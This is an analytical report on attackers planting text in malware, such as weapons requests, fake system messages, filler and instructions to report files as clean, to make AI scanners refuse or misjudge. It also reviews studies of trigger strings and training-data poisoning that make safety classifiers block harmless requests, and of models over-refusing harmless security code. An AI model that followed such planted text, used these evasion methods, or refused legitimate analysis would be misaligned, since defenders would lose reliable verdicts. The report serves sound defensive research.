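The leak also made later versions of the worm harder to attribute. TeamPCP and a criminal forum offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest attack with the code, and scored entrants by downloads of the packages they had poisoned. Both Raj and OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, attribute Hades to TeamPCP. They may be right, but by June a close resemblance to Shai-Hulud was weak evidence of who had written a piece of malware.

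### The Hades packages

SecurityWeek reports that by 5 June, attackers had used a version of the worm called Miasma to poison at least 57 npm packages, in more than 300 releases. That weekend, the security company Socket found a related version, called Hades, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to SC Media, the name comes from Greek mythology references in the GitHub repositories where the malware stored stolen data. The news site The Hacker News (2026) reports that the first batch contained 37 malicious files across 19 packages.

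Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports a second batch of 23 malicious releases, which followed almost immediately and brought the total to 60 on PyPI, or 471 including npm. Some of these packages were fakes that relied on users making a typing error, such as "rsquests" for the popular "requests". Others had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI or MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

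The six packages that Raj analyzed were legitimate, and were used in genomics, in recording patients' symptoms and traits, and in machine learning on networks of data. The attackers stole publishing credentials from two or three maintainers, then uploaded poisoned versions of all six packages in under a minute. Most users of these packages work in universities and biotech companies. Raj points out that they often have access to clinical data, cloud accounts and shared computing clusters.

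The malware ran when a user's own program loaded the package. It downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the file with the weapons comment at the top. The code then searched the computer for

- passwords and access keys for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services
- credentials for publishing code on GitHub, npm and other registries
- the contents of password managers
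- SSH keys, which it also used to copy itself to other machines
- keys for AI coding tools, including Claude, Codex and Gemini.

The malware could use the stolen credentials to publish more poisoned packages. It also added settings files to the victim's code projects so that it would run when a colleague opened a project in Claude Code or certain other editors.

The attackers tried to make the theft hard to stop. StepSecurity, another security company that analyzed Hades, found a background program that checked once a minute, for up to three days, whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked. If the owner had cancelled it, the program deleted the owner's personal files. The malware also sent data to Anthropic's web address with an invalid key. Anthropic's server would reject the request, but it would look like ordinary use of Claude to a company's network monitor.

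The weapons comment is at the top of a file of over five million characters. It didn't affect what the malware did, because comments don't run. It is written as a fake classified briefing, with a statement that the model's safety rules no longer apply, followed by requests for help with biological weapons and then nuclear weapons.

The false claim about safety rules resembles a jailbreak, which people usually write to avoid a refusal. It could still help attackers who wanted a refusal, because a crude jailbreak may be more likely to set off a filter than a plain question. If a model did obey, it would write about weapons instead of the malware, which would also suit the attackers.

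The companies that examined the file differ slightly on the comment's purpose. Raj calls it padding, meant to fill the part of the file that an AI tool or an ordinary scanner reads first. Socket thinks it could make the model refuse, lose track of its task, or settle on an answer before it reaches the malicious code. Cohen, who studied a sample from an npm package in the same campaign, thinks the attackers wanted a refusal. His reading fits the text best, because padding could have been about anything, and the attackers chose two subjects that AI companies work especially hard to block.

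They seem to have added the trick only in June. Zscaler, another security company, compared successive waves of the worm and recorded an attempt to evade AI scanners in the Hades packages but not in the two waves just before them.

### A second text, or a second reading

StepSecurity describes the start of the malicious file differently, as an instruction to an AI model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean infrastructure and write a report saying so. This is the older tactic, which Skynet's author tried. Cohen, by contrast, says the text in his sample was not meant to obtain a clean verdict.

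StepSecurity names version 0.8.101 of a package called ensmallen, the same version in which Raj found the weapons text, so the two accounts probably don't differ just because the attackers used different texts in different packages. The accounts also disagree about how the malware starts. Raj says a compiled component launches it and that the package's Python code is unchanged, while StepSecurity found the launcher in the Python code.

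One PyPI release can include separate files for different kinds of computer, so the two companies may have examined different files. One of them could also have misdescribed its file or combined details from several packages. ESET lists the two texts as separate findings from the same campaign but does not compare the files.

If the attackers did use both texts, they had some protection against not knowing which model would read the file. A model without a strict filter might follow the request to report the file as clean, and a model with one might stop at the weapons text. The two texts would not work well in a single file, though, because a filter that cuts off the model's answer also cuts off the false report.

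### Fake errors, filler and a nuclear request

Before Hades appeared, North Korean attackers seem to have tried to stop AI tools from giving a verdict on their malware, without mentioning weapons. Someone uploaded their program, a tool for spying on Mac computers, to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, named it macOS.Gaslight and attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. It copies browser data and the file where a Mac stores passwords, and it lets its operator run commands on the victim's machine.

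The program contains 38 fake system messages. An AI analysis tool usually puts markers around the material it examines, to separate it from the tool's own messages. The fake messages imitate these markers so that a model might mistake them for real messages from the tool. Some say that a login has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that an operation has failed repeatedly, and others are false security warnings. SentinelLABS thinks the author wanted the model to give up, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

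These messages are not trigger strings, because they don't depend on a safety filter. They work only if the model treats them as true, so they should work less well on a more capable model, unlike the weapons text. SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on a model.

ESET describes a file in another npm package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times ahead of a malicious script, and contained no false messages or forbidden subjects. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. At about five tokens per repetition, 40,000 repetitions would come to 200,000 tokens, enough to fill the context window of many models. A scanner might then receive an error, or it might shorten the file to fit and show the model only the repeated phrase, in which case the model could give a confident verdict on text that contained no malware.

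The Ukrainian case, which ESET calls GuardBreaker, is much more like Hades. Early in an attack, UAC-0099 used a short script to download MATCHBOIL, a program that installs further malware. ESET has seen only this group use MATCHBOIL. In a comment in the script, the attackers had written a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon.

ESET infers that UAC-0099 expected the target's defenses to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked whether the computer was running IDA or Wireshark, which analysts use to take programs apart and record network traffic. So the group thinks about who might examine its code. But a comment takes a minute to write and does no harm if no AI reads it, so including one doesn't show that the attackers knew what software this target used.

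GuardBreaker shows that the trick has spread beyond criminals who poison packages in bulk. Companies like Socket watch every upload to package registries, and many of them use several detection methods. A script sent to one organization may pass through only that organization's own defenses. If those rely heavily on an AI model, a refusal from the model could do more to help the script escape detection.

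### Did any scanner miss the malware?

The reports contain good evidence of what the attackers wrote and reasonable inferences about why, but very little about results.

| Case | Planted text | Probable aim | Reported effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Order to report no malware | Clean verdict | OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored it |
| Fake npm plugin | Assurance that the code is legitimate | Clean verdict | None |
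| GitHub account with leaked worm | Anthropic's test string | No verdict from Claude | None |
| macOS.Gaslight | Fake system messages | No verdict | None |
| Hades, according to Raj and Socket | Requests for weapons instructions | No verdict | Stopped Claude in a chat and, in a related sample, in Cohen's tests |
| Hades, according to StepSecurity | Order to report a clean package | Clean verdict | None |
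| Repetitive npm package | One phrase, repeated | No verdict, or a verdict on the filler | None |
| GuardBreaker | Request for nuclear weapon guidance | No verdict | None |

The chat in the table comes from Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. An X user asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to scan the Hades file, and the app paused the conversation. Tom's Hardware calls this test unscientific and assumes that companies set up dedicated malware scanners more carefully. It is more concerned about a developer who casually asks a chatbot whether a new package is safe and is told that it is. However, a developer whose chat paused would see that something had gone wrong.

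OSV states that the weapons text causes AI scanners to skip the file entirely, but it names no scanner and describes no test, so the statement is better read as describing what the attackers wanted. Raj found that about 20 minutes after the six Hades packages appeared, stolen data began to arrive in a GitHub account that the attackers were using. That doesn't mean an AI scanner had failed, since many people install packages without scanning them. It is also hard to tell which package the data came from, because it was encrypted and earlier Hades packages were stealing data too.

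Companies that monitor PyPI caught the six packages, and Endor Labs, where Raj works, reported them. They were in quarantine within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded the packages with Bun, which Python developers don't normally use for that, and this warning sign was visible without opening a file.

These reports can't show how often the trick succeeds, because they come from companies that found the malware. A company whose scanner let malware through when its AI check failed might never notice. If it did notice, it would have little reason to report it publicly, especially if it sold the scanner.

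Socket's report on Hades shows its AI scanner correctly identifying a malicious package called langchain-core-mcp. That package did not include the file with the weapons text, only a launcher that searched the computer for such a file. The detection is therefore not direct evidence that the text failed to stop the scanner, as a reader wondered when Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, quoted the report on his blog on 24 June.

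In a one-sentence comment, Schneier wrote that at least one malware developer was adding text about nuclear and biological weapons "in an effort to stop automatic AI analysis." He did not claim that it had worked. Another reader, Clive Robinson, pointed out that attackers could put the text in variable names instead of code comments, because a model reads the names as words even though the computer treats them only as labels. Attackers have already put such text outside code comments, as with the Gaslight messages inside a compiled program.

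Socket responded to the alarm by saying that the weapons text is "not a magical bypass." Conventional tools can still search for known patterns, detect an unusual amount of scrambled data in a file, decode it, or monitor what the program does when it runs. These methods don't use a language model, so the text can't trigger a refusal. Socket considers the trick a practical threat only to careless systems that show a file to a language model before doing anything else.

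That is a fair assessment of Hades, which conventional tools could recognize in several ways. Gaslight was harder for them to detect. A month after someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, none of the site's static engines, which examine a file without running it, detected it. Apple had added a rule for it in early June, but the rule recognizes only that exact file, so changing a single character would defeat it. A company might well turn to an AI model for help with a file like this, and a missing verdict would then matter more than it did with Hades.

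## How often does trigger text stop an AI scanner?

Nobody has published a reliable rate. In tests from 2026, weapons text stopped Claude every time in one study and made no difference in another, and the largest studies used other kinds of text. A proper measurement would give the same malicious files to the same model many times, with and without the planted text, and compare how often no verdict comes back:

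$$\text{effect} = P(\text{no verdict} \mid \text{text}) - P(\text{no verdict} \mid \text{no text}).$$

The subtraction matters because real malware can set off a cybersecurity filter without any trigger text. Each of the main published tests leaves out part of this comparison.

### One malicious file, five models

In June 2026, Cohen gave Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen a real sample from the Shai-Hulud campaign, including the attackers' own weapons text. He accessed the models as people normally do, through chatbots, the programming interface (API), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and a copy of Qwen running on a local machine.

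Claude's filter blocked the analysis by every route, while Gemini's blocked it only through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the obfuscated code.

Cohen concludes that the outcome depended on whether the model had a guardrail in front of it, and hardly at all on how capable the model was. The ChatGPT result doesn't fit this conclusion neatly, because ChatGPT probably had a filter for biological misuse too, and that filter let the analysis through. The reasoning model that makes OpenAI's final decision may be able to distinguish a malware report from a request for a weapon. This is a guess, but if it is right, a scanner can have a guardrail and still analyze files that contain trigger text.

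Cohen doesn't give the Gemini model versions, so the chatbot and the API may have been running different models as well as different filters.

He doesn't say how many times he ran each test, either, and this limits what anyone can conclude about rates. Suppose a filter blocks a file in all *n* of *n* attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lowest true block rate that remains plausible is

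$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the filter blocks the file on every attempt, the 95% lower confidence bound on its block rate is 5% after one attempt, 37% after three and 55% after five. A single block is therefore almost no evidence of how often the filter stops the file. At the same confidence level, it takes 59 blocks in a row to show that the rate is above 95%.

Cohen's test therefore shows that the attackers' text, together with the malware below it, could stop Claude and Gemini in June 2026. That may be all an attacker needs to know before pasting in a comment, but a company that wants to estimate how many files its scanner will miss also needs to know how often such files stop it.

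### Comments that ask for a clean verdict

The best-designed experiment on planted comments tested a different attack, in which comments assure AI reviewers that the code is legitimate. In March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) found scripts on its platform containing thousands of lines of such assurances in several languages. The company runs customers' code on its own network and uses language models to check it for abuse, so it wanted to know whether the assurances worked.

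Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing pages and a third were tools for disguising internet traffic. The researchers inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points in each script, then asked seven AI models to judge the original and altered versions. Three were what Cloudflare calls frontier models, and four were cheaper and faster. Cloudflare doesn't name the models. The study took 18,400 API calls.

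| Model | Detection with no comments | With 20 comments | With 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Adding 20 comments sharply reduced detection by one model, which had been the best of the seven without them, but made most of the others slightly more likely to flag the file. Averaged over all seven models, detection was 68% with no comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000. An attacker who didn't know which model would read the file would therefore have gained almost nothing from 20 comments and been caught more often with 1,000.

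Cloudflare reaches a more worrying conclusion about files in which comments made up less than 1% of the content, a range it calls the bypass zone. Detection averaged 53% in this range, compared with 67% for the original scripts. However, file size may explain some of the difference, because a comment is more likely to fall below 1% in a large file, and the models were already bad at large files. They caught only 18% of the original scripts over three megabytes, but at least 94% of those under 500 kilobytes.

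Cloudflare's breakdown by size suggests that this explains most of the drop. With 20 comments, detection fell from 18% to 12% among the largest scripts and rose from 94% to 99% among the smallest. Weighting each size group by its number of scripts gives 67% detection both with no comments and with 20. Putting malware in a large file reduced detection far more than any comments did.

This study covers missing verdicts only briefly. At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal. Cloudflare warns that such answers could paralyze an automated system, but it gives no rate for them and leaves malformed answers out of its comparison by comment share. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether comments persuade a model, but a measure of how often trigger text stops a scanner would need to include them.

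For a study published in October 2026, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos collected 84 samples of real attackers' malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. The samples date from January 2025 to July 2026 and belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. FRUITSHELL, the program with the false claim about prime numbers, is the oldest. Beginners copied its comment, which also appeared in ROZESHELL, a collection of scripts that Fetterman considers advanced.

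The best techniques produced an outcome that favored the attacker in about 35% of test runs, so the typical technique must have done worse. This figure doesn't show how often the model refused, because it doesn't separate runs where the model gave no verdict from runs where it called the file clean, as FRUITSHELL's author wanted.

Fetterman's figure is compatible with Cloudflare's average effect of about zero, though it looks much higher, because an attack can work on some models and still have little effect on average. An attacker who happened to face Cloudflare's most easily fooled model could use 20 comments to lower its detection rate by 23 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the files it would otherwise have caught.

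A 35% success rate would still matter to a careless company. In the earlier invented example, trigger text that worked 80% of the time cut detection from 95% to 57%. If it worked 35% of the time, detection would fall to about 78%.

### Refusals over harmless code

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* provides the clearest evidence against using weapons text to stop an AI scanner. Its author wanted to protect his website's code from AI tools, so he looked for ways to make Claude worse at untangling code. Between 22 March and 5 April 2026, he tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a harmless program that draws a network of connected points, in which he had planted various distractions. None of the inert text stopped Claude in seven tests.

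Only two of those tests seem to have included weapons text, though. One had weapons text alone, and the other combined all the distractions. He ran each once, in Claude Code, and got a completed answer both times. With only two attempts, the true block rate could still be as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level.

Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that planted trigger text will stop an AI scanner. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, the report on the malware aimed at Ukraine, describes the planted nuclear request as the kind that language models are known to decline. Models do decline it from a user, but Opus 4.6 read similar material inside a file, recognized that nobody was asking for it, and kept working.

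In API tests with three to six runs of each version, malware-like code had a much stronger effect than weapons text.

| What the model received | Model | Responses counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable functions built like malware | Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 |
| The same functions | Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model | 3 of 3 |
| Obfuscated harmless code with misleading names | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 5 |
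| The same code, with a practical reason for the request | Opus 4.6 | 1 of 5 |
| The same code, with a security-related request | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Malware-like functions added to the misleading names | Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 |

Making the request security-related raised refusals from none to all five, even though the code was harmless and contained no weapons text. This should worry anyone who builds a scanner, because a scanner's standing instructions tell the model to look for malware, which makes every request about security. But if this result held generally, scanners would constantly get refusals on ordinary files, and their developers would surely have noticed.

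Part of the explanation may be what the author counted as a refusal. He was testing whether models would refuse to untangle the code, and his software searched each response for phrases such as "malware", "I won't" and "do not run". He checked ten responses by hand, some of them to the security-related request, and agreed with the software every time, so the refusals were probably real. But a response such as "this is malware, do not run it" counts as a refusal even though it gives a scanner the correct verdict.

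In one test with realistic malware, Claude classified the whole file as malware and would not read further. That would be a success for a scanner, even though it would fail someone who wanted the code untangled. With the harmless program, however, a refusal would at best produce a false positive.

Counting refusals by phrase can also miss the outcome an attacker wants. When a classifier stops an answer at once, the response is empty, so the software would find none of the phrases and record no refusal. The author's files include the stop reason for each API response, which would reveal these cases, but he based his refusal rates on the phrases.

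When the author obfuscated the same malware-like functions, Claude Code deobfuscated them completely instead of refusing. He says it had entered "forensics mode". This was a single run, but most real malware is obfuscated, so the refusals over readable functions may be a poor guide to how scanners handle the files they usually see.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* supports the view that Opus 4.6 was hard to distract. In April 2026, researchers at this security company gave the model compiled programs and asked it to find the password hidden in each one without running it. In some programs they also hid text intended to make the model stop early or reach a wrong conclusion, but none of it worked. The researchers don't say how many attempts they made or whether any of the text mentioned weapons.

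Ordinary concealment worked much better than trigger text. The researchers obfuscated the program in various ways with a standard tool, and Opus 4.6 solved 8 of the 20 versions they could score. It solved none of those with several layers of obfuscation. They also built a program that looked like a plain encryption tool, with the real code hidden inside a modified library. When nobody told the model there was something to find, it described the encryption tool and reported nothing suspicious.

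Like Cloudflare's large files, these programs let an attacker get past a model without setting off any filter. But they take far more work than trigger text, because Elastic Security Labs needed several rounds of development with an AI model's help to make them.

### When older models refuse

Planted text can cause refusals without a separate classifier, at least in weaker models. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted to help programmers keep AI tools from analyzing their code. To each of ten harmless Python programs, they added a fragment of insecure code that never runs and labeled it as dangerous. Two small models, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, read each program three times. Each model refused in some, but fewer than half, of its 30 responses.

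In their main test, Rao and colleagues used 100 harmless programs from a public collection of solutions to programming problems. An automated search chose three alterations for each program, such as warning comments or alarming names. DeepSeek-Coder then refused 70% of the time and CodeLlama 84%. With randomly chosen alterations, they refused 26% and 21% of the time, respectively. A third small model, CodeGemma, never refused.

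They also tried the altered programs on models that the search had not used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, refused in over 40% of cases. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, several times the size of the models in the search, returned code for 93 of the 100 programs, so it refused at most seven. In one example, it identified the planted fragment as irrelevant and deleted it.

These percentages overstate how often safety training was responsible. Rao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort the written responses, and they used one category for both refusals and statements that the code was too hard to untangle. Some of the planted comments also told the model to return nothing, so a model that obeyed could have been counted in that category too. The share of refusals in CodeLlama's 84% is therefore unknown.

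They attribute CodeGemma's zero to weak safety training, because its technical report doesn't describe any safety training in detail and Gemma 3, a newer model from the same company, refused often. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The study is evidence that trigger text can work on more than classifiers. A small or old model may treat the planted text as genuine and refuse even without a classifier, and some companies run small models locally to save money or keep their files private. The weapons text did not stop Cohen's local Qwen model, though he doesn't give its size.

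### Why did Claude block one file and read another?

Claude ignored weapons text in the spring of 2026 and stopped at it in June. The tests differ in almost every respect.

| | *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* | Elastic Security Labs | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | March–April 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Claude, version not given |
| Route | Claude Code | Agent with reverse-engineering tools | Chatbot, API and Claude Code |
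| Planted text | Weapons prompts | Hidden text meant to end or mislead the analysis | Weapons text styled as classified documents |
| Surrounding code | Harmless drawing program | Harmless password puzzle | Real malware |
| Outcome | Continued | Continued | Blocked by every route |

With so few runs, luck could explain the difference. If Cohen tried each of the three Claude routes once, all three of his runs were blocked, while neither of the two spring runs that included weapons text was. If all five runs had the same chance of a block and three were blocked, there would be a one in ten chance that all three were Cohen's. That is low enough to justify looking for another cause, but it doesn't rule out luck.

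The access route alone can't explain the difference, because Claude Code read the file in the spring and blocked Cohen's file in June. Routes do matter in other cases, such as Gemini, which behaved differently in the chatbot and through the API. Claude Code did not refuse the combination of misleading names and malware-like functions in its only run, while the API version of the test produced five refusals out of five.

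The June blocks cut off analyses that were already correct, which is good evidence that a classifier caused them. In the spring, the model wrote its own judgment of the planted text without interruption.

But this only identifies what stopped the answer in June. Anthropic's classifiers could already stop answers from its Claude 4 models in 2025, so Opus 4.6 probably had one too. In the spring, either that classifier wasn't set to detect this kind of material, or it scanned the exchange and didn't block it.

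A stricter filter on a newer model would explain both results. Anthropic retrains its classifiers, and the tests were at least two months apart. The X user whose chat paused over the Hades file in June was using Claude Fable, not Opus 4.6. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has published a test of the same file on both models.

The wording may also have mattered, though no one has compared the spring and June texts. They were similar in kind, since the spring text took the form of system prompts and the Hades comment included fake system instructions, according to the passage Schneier quotes. But the June text may have been longer or more explicit, which could affect a classifier that scores content.

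Finally, the surrounding code was harmless in the spring and malicious in June. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation, because Anthropic's filters cover malware development, and malware-like functions set off refusals in the spring when weapons text did not. But the model seems to have written those refusals itself. They also disappeared in Claude Code when the author obfuscated the functions, and Cohen's malware was obfuscated too.

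Cohen calls the malware ordinary and treats the attackers' weapons text as the reason Claude stopped. He is probably right, since a filter that blocked ordinary malware every time would make Claude nearly useless to companies like his. But if the malware alone was enough to stop Claude, the text made no difference. Cohen could have checked by deleting the comment that contained the text and sending the file again.

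The most likely explanation is that Claude's filter in June was stricter about weapons text than the one on Opus 4.6 in the spring, perhaps even more so when the text came with real malware. The evidence supports a stricter filter, but the effect of real malware is conjecture that a few dollars' worth of API calls could test.

### Small samples, interested testers and changing filters

| Study | Files | Models | Planted text | Main result | Main gap |
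|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 1 real malware sample | Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen | Attackers' weapons text | Claude blocked by every route, Gemini by API only | No version of the file without the text; no run counts |
| Fetterman | 84 malware samples | Language models used for malware analysis | Attackers' instructions to AI tools | Best techniques favored the attacker in about 35% of runs | Figure doesn't separate missing verdicts from clean ones |
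| *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* | Variants of 2 harmless programs | Opus 4.6, a few runs on Haiku 4.5 | Weapons text, malware-like functions, misleading names | Weapons text had no effect; malware-like functions caused refusals | About 2 runs with weapons text |
| Rao and colleagues | 100 harmless programs | 3 small models, then 7 others | Warnings, alarming names, insecure code | Refusals from 0% to 84% on the small models, over 40% on GPT-4o | Refusals mixed with failures |
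| Cloudflare | 100 malicious or abusive scripts | 7 unnamed models | Assurances that the code is safe | Average detection unchanged by 20 comments | No rate for missing verdicts |
| Elastic Security Labs | Versions of one password puzzle | Opus 4.6 | Text meant to end or mislead the analysis | No effect | Number of attempts not given |

The most relevant evidence comes from the smallest samples. Cohen's file is the only malware in the table known to contain weapons text, and the spring study added perhaps two harmless files. The large studies cover hundreds of files in total, but their text was planted for a different purpose.

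Cloudflare's method would work just as well for weapons text. Sending 100 malicious files in two versions to five models, ten times each, would take 10,000 calls, just over half as many as Cloudflare made. Researchers would have to count missing verdicts as a result instead of discarding them. They would also need the vendors' permission, or have to accept some risk to their accounts, because thousands of files about weapons could look like misuse.

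Four of the six studies come from companies that sell security products. These companies see real malware before anyone else does, so they are well placed to run such tests, but they also gain customers when people worry about attacks or distrust a simple AI scanner. Not all of their findings help them sell products. Cohen's is alarming, but Fetterman says the technique takes little effort and works inconsistently, and Elastic Security Labs reports that its own attempts failed. The other two studies looked for ways to protect code from AI tools, so the researchers wanted refusals and picked text likely to produce them.

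Vendors also change their filters without notice. Cohen warns that his results will change as the filters do, and Anthropic's published test string went from stopping Claude completely to doing nothing within a few months. Cohen's June result may already be out of date, and trigger text could now work more or less often than he found. A company that relies on a scanner would have to repeat the test on its own setup whenever the vendor changes the model or the filter.

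## Can a trigger be found when no vendor publishes one?

Yes, automated search has found strings of about 30 characters that make one safety classifier that anyone can download block nearly every request. The same kind of search did much worse against commercial models that researchers could only query, and no published test seems to cover the filters that AI companies use now. Users have also found triggers by accident, including a handful of personal names that stopped ChatGPT from responding in late 2024.

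### Searching for false alarms

Someone who can see a classifier's score for a text, or even just the verdict, can change the text slightly, check whether the change helped, and repeat. Jailbreak researchers use this method to get a harmful request below the blocking threshold, but it works just as well to push a harmless one above it.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) introduced the general idea before chatbots had safety filters. The researchers searched for short sequences of tokens that would force a chosen prediction when added to any input. One target was a model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding one word made the model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow. A trigger made for a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also worked on a larger version.

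For a safety filter, let *M* be a set of ordinary requests that the classifier *f* lets through. The attacker wants a fixed string *t* that brings

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} f(m \oplus t)$$

as close as possible to 1. *S(t)* is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks once *t* is attached.

Finding *t* is easier than writing a jailbreak in one respect. The attacker doesn't want an answer, so *t* can be gibberish, whereas a jailbreak has to leave the harmful request clear enough for the model to answer. The added difficulty is that *t* has to work on requests the attacker has never seen, while a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt.

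### Thirty characters against Llama Guard

Zhang and colleagues seem to have been the first to study this systematically for language-model safeguards, in a paper first released in 2024. Their attacker usually tampers with a user's saved prompt template. The attacker either has the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output (white-box), or can only send requests and read the responses (black-box). They also considered attackers who corrupt a model's training data, with or without planting a hidden trigger.

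The harmless requests came from public collections of general questions, programming tasks, math, logic and reading comprehension. The researchers used some for the search and kept others for testing. They attacked three versions of Llama Guard, a small chat model called Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They repeated each attack 20 times and averaged the results.

The white-box search favored strings that made an "unsafe" verdict likely, were short, and did not resemble an openly harmful request. These are some of the results for Llama Guard 3, the newest version tested:

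| Restriction on the string | Position in the request | Harmless requests blocked | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End | 98.8% | 40 |
| None | Start | 94.4% | 34 |
| None | Random | 83.5% | 37 |
| No special characters | End | 97.4% | 30 |
| No special characters or listed toxic words | End | 97.6% | 49 |
| No special characters or listed toxic words | Random | 81.8% | 57 |

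The strings made little sense, but some contained alarming words. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that models often refuse harmless requests because of superficial cues such as safety-related keywords, and that jailbreak detectors have the same problem. Keywords can't be the whole explanation, though, because banning a list of toxic words made the strings for Llama Guard 3 longer but no less effective.

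The attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often on Llama Guard 3 than on the original Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have neglected attacks that deliberately cause false alarms. Training a classifier to catch disguised harmful requests might also make it more suspicious of garbled text, but the researchers didn't test this.

The attack worked less well when the string was in a random position rather than a fixed one, and on the original Llama Guard the difference was large (54% in a random position, 96% at the end). Long requests were also harder to block than short ones. The longest request in the study had about 3,000 characters, whereas the malicious Hades file has over five million, so these success rates may not apply to malware scanners at all.

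Unlike the attacker in this study, a malware author has the advantage of knowing the file in advance, so the string needs to work only with that file and whatever instructions the scanner adds, not with every possible request. But an optimised trigger's stealth is of little use in a file that nobody reads. That may be why the known cases in malware use plain requests for weapons instructions, which require no search.

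### When the attacker can only send requests

Without access to the parameters, the search still found strings of about 12 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block 85% of harmless requests when placed at the end, and 51% when placed at random positions. The best results on OpenAI's models were 53% for GPT-3.5 and 15.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers report a similarly low rate for Google's Gemini.

They suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it is a reasoning model, and that nonsense text affects such models less. This is doubtful, since "reasoning model" normally means one that works through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4o doesn't. It may just have been better at recognizing that the string was meaningless. The tests on OpenAI's models also seem to have measured refusals by the models themselves, so they are weak evidence about the separate classifiers that vendors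 now run alongside their models.

An attacker could instead make a string that triggers a public classifier and try it on a private one. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 got 66% of requests blocked on Llama Guard 2 (a close relative), 28% on the original Llama Guard, and 0.7% on GPT-4o.

An attacker who can corrupt a model's training data can create a trigger instead of finding one. Zhang and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to refuse 57% of harmless requests by training it on ten examples of a harmless request followed by a refusal. They then used 20 examples to teach it to refuse when a particular sentence was present, which worked 78% of the time. The sentence was a bland instruction that a reviewer would be unlikely to question. GPT-4o was again less susceptible, with rates of 2% and 12.5% respectively. This attack matters mainly to companies that fine-tune a model (train it further for their own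 purposes) on data they haven't checked.

The researchers also tried two existing defenses against the white-box attack. One makes small random changes to each request to try to break the string, and the other adds protective text found through a separate search. At best, these cut the attack's success rate to about 40%. But with the protective text, or with one form of random change, the classifier caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked over 10% of harmless ones, so a vendor would lose most of the filter's value to guard against an attack that might never happen.

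### Tests on newer filters

The newest test of deliberate false alarms, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses images. In its scenario, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of harmless photographs and posts them online. When someone uploads one to an AI service and asks an ordinary question about it, the service's filter rejects the request. The researchers tested four downloadable classifiers that check images and text together. At the larger of two limits on pixel changes, the altered images set off the classifiers 76% to 86% of the time.

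The attack depended on having the classifier's parameters. Images made for one classifier set off the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the classifiers process images. Compressing the images as JPEG files, as many websites do, reduced the success rate only from 78% to 71% in one test.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of optimised text triggers on the commercial classifiers now in use. The 15.5% figure for GPT-4o is a poor guide to a 2026 system with separate classifiers. Vendors could run such a test without facing query limits or account suspensions, and may already have done so.

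Some developers search for false alarms to prevent them. In *DACE* (2026), an attacking model rewrites harmless prompts to look like jailbreak attempts, so a defending model can learn not to reject them. The rewritten prompts are meant to be realistic requests, so this training might do little to prevent false alarms set off by a string of gibberish.

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) slowed guardrails down instead. They planted text that kept the guardrails reasoning for so long that the agents waiting for them stalled.

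### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name David Mayer ended their conversations. ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", and users had to open a new chat to continue (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*). According to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer ChatGPT breaks when asked about two law professors*, the name had this effect anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation.

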